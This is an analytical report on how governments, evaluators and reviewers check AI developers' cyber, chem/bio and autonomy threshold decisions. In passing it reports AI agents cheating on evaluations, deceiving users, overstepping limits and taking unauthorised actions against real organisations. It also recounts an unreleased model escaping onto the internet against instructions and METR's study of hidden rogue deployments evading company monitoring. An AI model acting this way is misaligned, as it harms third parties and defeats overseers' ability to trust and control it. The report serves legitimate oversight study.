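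Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Yet in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports fast progress between March and October, when its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

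Both accounts can be right. Fitting METR's curve to those two groups of tasks, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These figures are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve is extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in either group. But they show how agents can get much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on fairly short ones. Forecasters will therefore see much faster progress if they track the 50% horizon than if they track the 80% horizon.

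Success rates also depend on the type of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. A company could raise its overall success rate by giving agents more monitoring to do.

Naam's evidence is strongest against the idea that AI can already do research by itself, which is what OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's staff-replacement test are about. It is weaker against a claim that AI has doubled a company's pace, because the success rates cover only what agents finish alone, and a researcher can still save hours by correcting a failed attempt.

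## Government cyber tests across developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the same cybersecurity tests to models from several developers, whereas METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 with different measures. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic treated its model as too dangerous for a normal release.

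### The simulated attack

AISI has a large set of short hacking puzzles, but the best models now solve nearly all of them. The six longest would each take an expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

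AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones and describes the final goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range.

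Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the short puzzles. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so it would probably have finished more runs with a higher limit.

AISI runs its cyber tests with the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests and answers, switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it does this, and has usually allowed internet access too, to find the most a model can do. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

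In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models and found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. In response, it is now building tighter network controls into its ranges. This is sensible, but the controls may make the same range harder for newly tested models than it was for earlier ones.

AISI also has to deal with models cheating, the problem that made METR's estimate for Sol depend so heavily on the scoring rule. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some runs. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand. As far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results, but they can't rule out cheating they missed.

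The range is easier to attack than a real company because nobody defends it, the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts, and the designers made sure a route to the goal exists. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

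### What ten runs can show

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber test The Last Ones. AISI later received a newer version, which finished twice as often. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the test to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, and reported that the best two closed models had finished 6 and 7 out of 10 runs.

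| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the underlying success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Best closed model in the July comparison | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The last column shows how little ten runs reveal about a model's underlying success rate, meaning the share of runs it would finish if the tester could repeat the test indefinitely. The column uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. If a model finishes a share p̂ of n runs, the ends of the interval are:

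$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p̂ = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula gives limits of 0.108 and 0.603, or about 11% and 60%.

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%, so the versions could have the same underlying rate. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of results, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the versions were equally good. The two versions finished 9 of their 20 runs in total. Of the 167,960 ways to choose which 9 runs are finished, 62,120 split them between the versions at least as unevenly as 3 and 6, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

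The later version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This gave AISI another reason to think that the later version was stronger, but the evidence is again fairly weak. If the first version had also made ten attempts and failed them all, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.21. The later version was probably better, but the finished runs alone don't establish that.

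The test can still distinguish between models with very different scores. Kimi K3 scored 1 out of 10 and the best closed model scored 7 out of 10, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02.

A tester who wanted a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model, or 4 to 5 billion tokens per model at 100 million tokens a run. Counting the steps completed would take fewer tokens, because it records how far each failed run got. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, although Opus never finished.

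A model that gets stuck on one step never attempts the later ones, so counting steps doesn't measure its ability on them. The Cooling Tower range is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before that equipment. AISI therefore couldn't conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks.

This uncertainty would matter a great deal if a developer tied its threshold to the range. If the threshold were finishing at least half of all runs, neither 3 in 10 nor 6 in 10 would show whether a model had reached it, because both results are compatible with underlying rates above and below 50%. If the threshold were finishing at least one run in ten, every model in the table would have reached it. But a model with an underlying rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time, so whether it reached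 the threshold would depend partly on luck.

### Different responses to the same score

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. The first point fits AISI's results, though with ten runs each, two models that both scored 3 could still differ noticeably in ability. The second is weaker, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards, whereas AISI tests models without their cyber classifiers. The absence of a catastrophe may show that the safeguards worked or that few people tried to get around them, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

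The companies' formal decisions are even harder to compare. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated none as Critical until September, so it placed GPT-5.5 below Critical.

Anthropic has no matching pair of verdicts. The system card for Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity in a separate section from the evaluations of chemical and biological weapons and of autonomy. Anthropic's August risk report left cyberattacks out of its main threat models. That omission does not show that Anthropic's models were below a cyber threshold, since the company had treated Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a serious danger four months earlier.

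Google would handle the same score differently because it sets an alert threshold for cyberattacks below its actual threshold. A model that finished 3 runs in 10 could trigger the alert without Google deciding that the model had reached the actual threshold.

The same result of 3 in 10 on AISI's test could lead one company to restrict a release without a formal verdict, another to report "below Critical", and a third to raise an alert, and all three could be right about the model. AISI uses the same tasks, budget and grader for each company, but each company applies its own threshold and decision rule.

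Developers could make their verdicts directly comparable by writing their thresholds in terms of the range, for example as a success rate over 50 runs, but the comparison would soon stop being useful. By late July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had all finished The Last Ones, so a threshold set at that level in April would have stopped distinguishing the leading models within about four months. AISI is working on harder ranges with active defenders, and developers would have to update their thresholds each time it replaced a range.

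### OpenAI's determination on Astra

In August 2026, before announcing that Astra was Critical, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

In its announcement, OpenAI defined a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

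Finishing AISI's range, even in ten runs out of ten, would not show that a model meets either condition, because the range's network is not hardened and already contains a route to the goal. The range was more useful for ruling out the Critical level, since a model that always fails against an undefended network is unlikely to beat a defended one. It became much less useful for this once the leading models could finish it.

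OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the harder tests that OpenAI relied on. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

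OpenAI's own experts then gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software and asked it to find a way in. They could step in for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to try again on the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

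The outside firm Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved.

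An evaluator with only Irregular's results could reasonably have decided that Astra was below Critical, since both conditions require success against hardened targets. OpenAI's experts saw such successes, but they may have used "hardened" more loosely than Irregular did, or elicited more of the model's capability. They let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once and search the web, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. It is also debatable whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems.

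OpenAI rated the model Critical, which requires stronger safeguards, so it is unlikely to have interpreted the evidence in its own favour. But "many" and "hardened" are vague enough that OpenAI could reach the opposite verdict about a later model on similar evidence.

### The US institute

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, agreed with the UK institute in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. That year, the two tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. For o1, US AISI (2024) described its cyber tasks, the software that ran the model, how many times the model attempted each task and how it reviewed the transcripts, all of which outsiders need to know to judge how hard the testers tried.

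Several of CAISI's later publications assess Chinese models. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading US ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download. A government can test such a model without asking the developer for access. It needs much more cooperation from the developer to test a closed model with the safeguards off, as CAISI and AISI did with the US models they compared with Kimi K3.

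They published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and shortly before the company planned to release the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It fully exploited none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, whereas the best models fully exploited 20 on average, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

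Kimi K3 was less capable than the US models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the US models have. A ranking by capability therefore doesn't show which model poses the most risk. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable US model, especially once Kimi K3's weights are public and nobody can withdraw them.

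Even government results can differ on how two models compare. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of The Last Ones on average, while Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps in AISI's earlier test. CAISI's overall score combines several benchmarks, so good results on short tasks can offset a poor result on long attacks. Two developers could reasonably disagree about which model is more dangerous if one has a threshold for help with individual flaws and the other has a threshold for complete attacks.

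Test settings can affect scores even when two testers use the same public benchmark. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts would earn full credit 67% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's test and Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's, but these scores are directly comparable only if both testers used similar rules and budgets. Astra is still clearly the stronger model here, but a gap of a few points between a government's score and a developer's would mean very little.

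### Whether the institutes judge determinations

Neither institute appears to have publicly ruled on whether a developer's threshold determination was right. As of late October 2026, AISI's online publication list included capability tests, safeguard tests and incident reports, but no title or summary announced such a ruling. In May, AISI wrote that its evidence could not show when AI would reach "any particular capability threshold". CAISI's assessments of Chinese models compare them with other models instead of with a company's framework.

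AISI published a test of Astra on 28 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI's determination. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. This matters for safety, but it concerns what Astra tends to do without permission, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what it is able to do.

The institutes have reasons not to rule on whether a model has crossed a developer's safety threshold. AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably offer less access next time. The institute would also have to decide what the developer meant by words such as "many" and "hardened", and the developer could respond by changing the wording. If the institutes give developers their opinions in private, the public cannot compare those opinions with the developers'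 published determinations.

A government body could still settle some questions that the public can't. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products that Astra broke into, because some may still be vulnerable. That is justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the targets were as well protected as OpenAI says. An institute that already handles unreleased models could examine those details in confidence and publish only whether it agreed with OpenAI's assessment.

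## Outside review of chemical and biological weapons thresholds

Nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, whereas AISI can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated company network. Developers therefore use harmless stand-ins and ask experts to interpret the results, so outside reviewers have few scores to reproduce and must assess a lot of judgement. In September 2026, outside reviewers who had only the published evidence agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons, but objected that the decision depended too heavily on a few experts.

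### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and another for new ones, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist for the whole job. In the policy's footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, and suggests that there might be hundreds of these world-leading specialists. It compares the team's abilities with what the team could do using the best AI models of 2023.

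OpenAI's High level resembles CB-1 because it covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, but OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Its Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process itself using connected equipment. A model that made leading specialists far more effective but couldn't replace one could therefore reach OpenAI's Critical level but not CB-2.

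The wording of CB-2 has also changed. The Next Web reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models did not meet the new threshold. It acknowledged that the models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift (help beyond what they could get without the model), so the models might well have crossed the old threshold.

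One argument for the new wording is that almost any good research assistant "significantly helps" a research team. Mowshowitz accepts scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A model could save a weapons team years by removing dozens of small obstacles, none of which would require a world-leading specialist.

### Safeguards as a precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 protections, a package of security controls and filters against weapons-related requests. It had not found that the model had reached the threshold, but it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who had basic science training. The company was more definite a year later about Claude Mythos Preview, which had likely crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a page of unofficial notes on that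 model's evaluations.

A customer might notice little difference between these two determinations, because both lead to similar safeguards. But "cannot rule out" depends on the developer's evidence as well as the model's capabilities. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One runs a few weak tests, remains unsure and adds safeguards as a precaution. The other runs a thorough trial, finds little effect and reports "not reached". The first company's model would look more dangerous only because the company tested it less thoroughly.

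Precautionary determinations are also hard for outsiders to dispute, because the developer has claimed only to be uncertain. This drawback seems acceptable when a mistake could kill many people. However, the number of precautionary determinations does not measure how many models have dangerous abilities.

The precaution had a large gap from the start. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

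Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still revised its February rating for the risk from known weapons from "very low" to "low". A reviewer who worked only from the February report would have had little chance of finding the problem, because Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk when writing it.

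### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, so the open question was whether it also had CB-2 abilities. Developers have three main ways to investigate such questions. In red-teaming, people with different levels of expertise try to get useful help from the model and judge its answers. In human trials, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. Automated tests score the model's answers without human involvement.

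Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* estimated in 2025 that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmark results are the easiest to compare between companies, but they may be weak evidence of whether a model could stand in for a specialist.

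For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming. The model did not show the strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance that experts would expect from a leading specialist. The September reviewers noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Such small panels can easily miss a dangerous ability. If one expert in four would notice it and the experts work independently, a panel of three will miss it 42% of the time, and a panel of ten about 6% of the time. Adding experts helps much less if they all try the same kinds of question.

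The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on biological sequence design, had underestimated the model because human participants received more resources. The humans had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. They estimated that a suitable scientist would be paid $150 to $250 an hour, so the human's time would cost $300 to $750. After considering the other resources, they estimated that the humans had received two to ten times as much as the model.

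The comparison with a human participant may matter less than the one with the threat, because CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars, which would be unlikely to stop at $50 of tokens. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with more computing power, or justify the limit. If the score stopped rising well below the level of concern as the budget increased, the low budget would be only a minor objection.

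Anthropic's reliance on experts is understandable, because nobody has a good way to score strategic judgement automatically. But a model's weak strategic judgement offers only limited reassurance. Mowshowitz points out that a group may lack one particular piece of knowledge rather than a strategy, in which case even a short exchange could help. A well-funded team would also have its own people to spot the model's bad plans.

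Expert panels are also slow, and the reviewers expected them to become impractical as models improve faster. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outside groups a near-final version to assess other risks, such as autonomy. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is only weak confirmation, because they saw the evidence Anthropic had chosen to publish.

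### What a specialist reviewer could add

The September reviewers wanted, at a minimum, an outside assessor who could see all the non-public data behind a determination, ask follow-up questions and publish conclusions about the risk. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a description of how this could work.

SecureBio has relevant expertise. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that its AI team tripled in size in 2025 and focused on whether models meaningfully expand harmful capabilities, which is harder to test than whether they know biology. But *SecureBio*, another page of the unofficial notes on Mythos Preview, lists several automated tests that SecureBio helped to develop and Anthropic used. When SecureBio reviews Anthropic's evidence, it may therefore be judging tests it helped to develop. It probably knows their weaknesses better than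 anyone else, but it has less reason than an unconnected reviewer to emphasise them.

Anthropic's policy allows it to send different chapters of a risk report to different specialists, so a biology group does not have to judge the material on AI research. Reviewers have 30 days to comment. They may publish criticism as long as they do not reveal confidential information, including matters of national security. METR worked under stricter terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Some of the evidence on weapons will still be too dangerous to publish, so readers will have to rely on a reviewer's assessment of it.

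Outside review is compulsory only if the AI research threshold has been crossed, so Anthropic could conclude that a model had crossed CB-2, redact most of the reasoning behind that conclusion and still not have to bring in a reviewer. Anthropic now says it has crossed the AI research threshold, so its next heavily redacted report on models past that threshold should require an outside reviewer for every section, including those on weapons.

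A reviewer would also have to assess estimates that cannot come from model tests. According to rud.is, in August Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty. Mowshowitz reports the estimates behind this rating: a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

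Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one actor, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends and would be consistent with there being about ten such actors. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. Someone could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still reject the "low" rating.

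### What direct evidence costs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

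Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. The result doesn't show that the models were useless, because with so few successes the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

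$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, or 500 in total.

The actual trial was already expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or roughly 22,600 hours of paid time in total, and the trial also required staff and a fully equipped laboratory. A trial of 500 people on the same schedule would take about 74,000 hours of paid participant time.

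The researchers got more information from partial progress. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of its members completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In an earlier RAND study, summarised in EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, access to AI made no statistically significant difference to attack planning.

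Participants could use Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had applied safeguards as a precaution just before the trial. The result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't rule out a worrying amount of help, and an interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't rule it out either.

The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the paper appeared six months after that. The models often got sequences and materials wrong, and many participants struggled to get good help from them. About 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. The result could be different with better models and novices more used to working with them, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst case. The trial also has little bearing on Mythos 5.1, because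 testing novices can't show whether a model could replace a leading specialist.

Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it needs hands-on skill they can't get from text, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. This weakens a common argument for reassurance, that novices will fail at laboratory work because they lack such skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on this argument may create a false sense of security. Other tasks proved harder than expected, so the trial doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows how poorly experts can predict which steps will stop a beginner.

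### STREAM and what system cards leave out

Most determinations will continue to rely on cheaper tests, so readers need to know how developers ran them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard with 28 criteria. Some of the criteria are alternatives, so a test normally has to meet 22 or 23 of them.

| Part of the checklist | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
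|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What result would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | Number of questions, who or what graded them, how far human graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, methods used to get the best performance |
| Model performance | Number of runs, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people performed, or why a human comparison was unsuitable |
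| Interpretation | What would have changed the conclusion, time allowed to study the results, notable disagreements |

These disclosures would help readers compare test results, which is harder than it now looks. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, for example, it changed a public biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that o3's score could not be compared directly with another company's multiple-choice score.

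It is hard to say how well recent system cards meet the STREAM standard, because nobody appears to have published a comparison for the 2026 cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, but developers published all three before STREAM existed. The September reviewers did not grade the Mythos 5.1 evidence against STREAM, but two gaps they noted correspond to items on its checklist. They could not tell whether Anthropic had elicited the model's best performance, and they wanted to see results with larger computing budgets.

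The standard also leaves out much of the evidence that decided the Mythos 5.1 case. Its first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on human trials, whereas Anthropic relied mainly on expert red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues intend the standard to grade how developers report their tests, so a developer could score well by fully describing a weak test.

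They recommend that when details are too dangerous to publish, developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the model report. Anthropic could have done this with its expert panels. The outside body could have confirmed how many specialists took part and how much they disagreed, without revealing what the specialists had asked the model.

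## Assessments that cover several developers at once

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks and asked the same questions about each. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations that no human knew about, but could not have kept them going against serious resistance. METR gave this as a joint conclusion about all four companies, so readers can't use it to rank them. Two other projects compare developers more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year.

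### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May and covers 16 February to 16 March. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.

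METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked what harmful actions agents could take (means), whether they might try (motive) and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards (opportunity).

METR judged the means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents were much better at engineering than at stealth or strategic judgement.

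To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents in which agents knowingly went beyond what a user wanted. It rated how far each agent overstepped and how much it did to avoid detection. The incidents came from system cards, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* puts the total at 44. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

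On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied and it was not foolproof.

METR therefore thought that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. This was largely because the agents had poor judgement and were bad at stealth. These limits may not last, because developers are trying hard to improve their models' judgement. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

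### What the companies could withhold

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

| Material | What a company could do | What METR would tell readers |
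|---|---|---|
| Its participation | Leave at any point before approving its non-public information for the report | Nothing |
| Its non-public information | Redact it or make it anonymous | That something was missing, if METR considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| The public report | Comment on the draft, with no right to approve it | Not applicable |

The developers had no right of approval, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements and on the terms of a later review of Anthropic alone. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed in October that Anthropic could have vetoed that later review.

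The right to leave silently is more troubling. A company with embarrassing results has the most reason to leave, and readers would not know it had taken part. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly to protect its working relationships, and that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

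A commenter on METR's summary objected, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR answers that it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

That answer is fairly convincing for the main conclusion, which was published even though it was unwelcome news about all four companies. It is less convincing for information about any one company. A company would want to redact a damaging detail about itself, and METR might accept the redaction if it didn't change the overall result.

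### Why METR assessed companies instead of single models

An assessment at launch mostly concerns what customers could do with a model and whether its safeguards would stop them. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin argues that testing only the model leaves out opportunity, which depends on how secure the company's systems are. For example, he says Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but he wasn't sure whether it was in force by May. The same model could therefore pose a greater risk inside one company than another.

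A launch assessment can also come too late, because employees may use a model for months before customers get it, and a company may never release its best one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In the Hugging Face attack, one of the models involved was unreleased. In the other case, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

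METR's approach could cover such models because it assessed what each company was using during a set period, whether or not the company planned to sell it. METR considers this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public launch. It tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

Assessing companies at intervals has its own gaps. METR published its findings about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, by which time a company could have started using a stronger model. The report covered what agents might do inside a company, so it can't replace tests of whether customers could use a model to make weapons or attack computer networks.

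METR also did not decide whether any company had reached one of its own thresholds. Its findings would be more relevant to some of those thresholds than to others. Google's tracked level for misalignment covers models that might undermine human control, which is close to what METR studied. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research are about replacing researchers or speeding up progress, and an agent could start a small rogue deployment without being able to do either.

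### Why the report can't support a ranking

METR tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Its joint conclusion could be true even if one company were much more exposed than the other three. The private reports, which outsiders don't have, might show such differences.

Even if METR had published a verdict on each company, the verdicts would have been based on different evidence. Each company supplied its most capable model at the time, but the companies were at different stages of development. A company that finished a much stronger model on 17 March would have been judged on the older one. Wiblin also noted that METR didn't say whether it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which makes it hard to check the findings against a particular system card.

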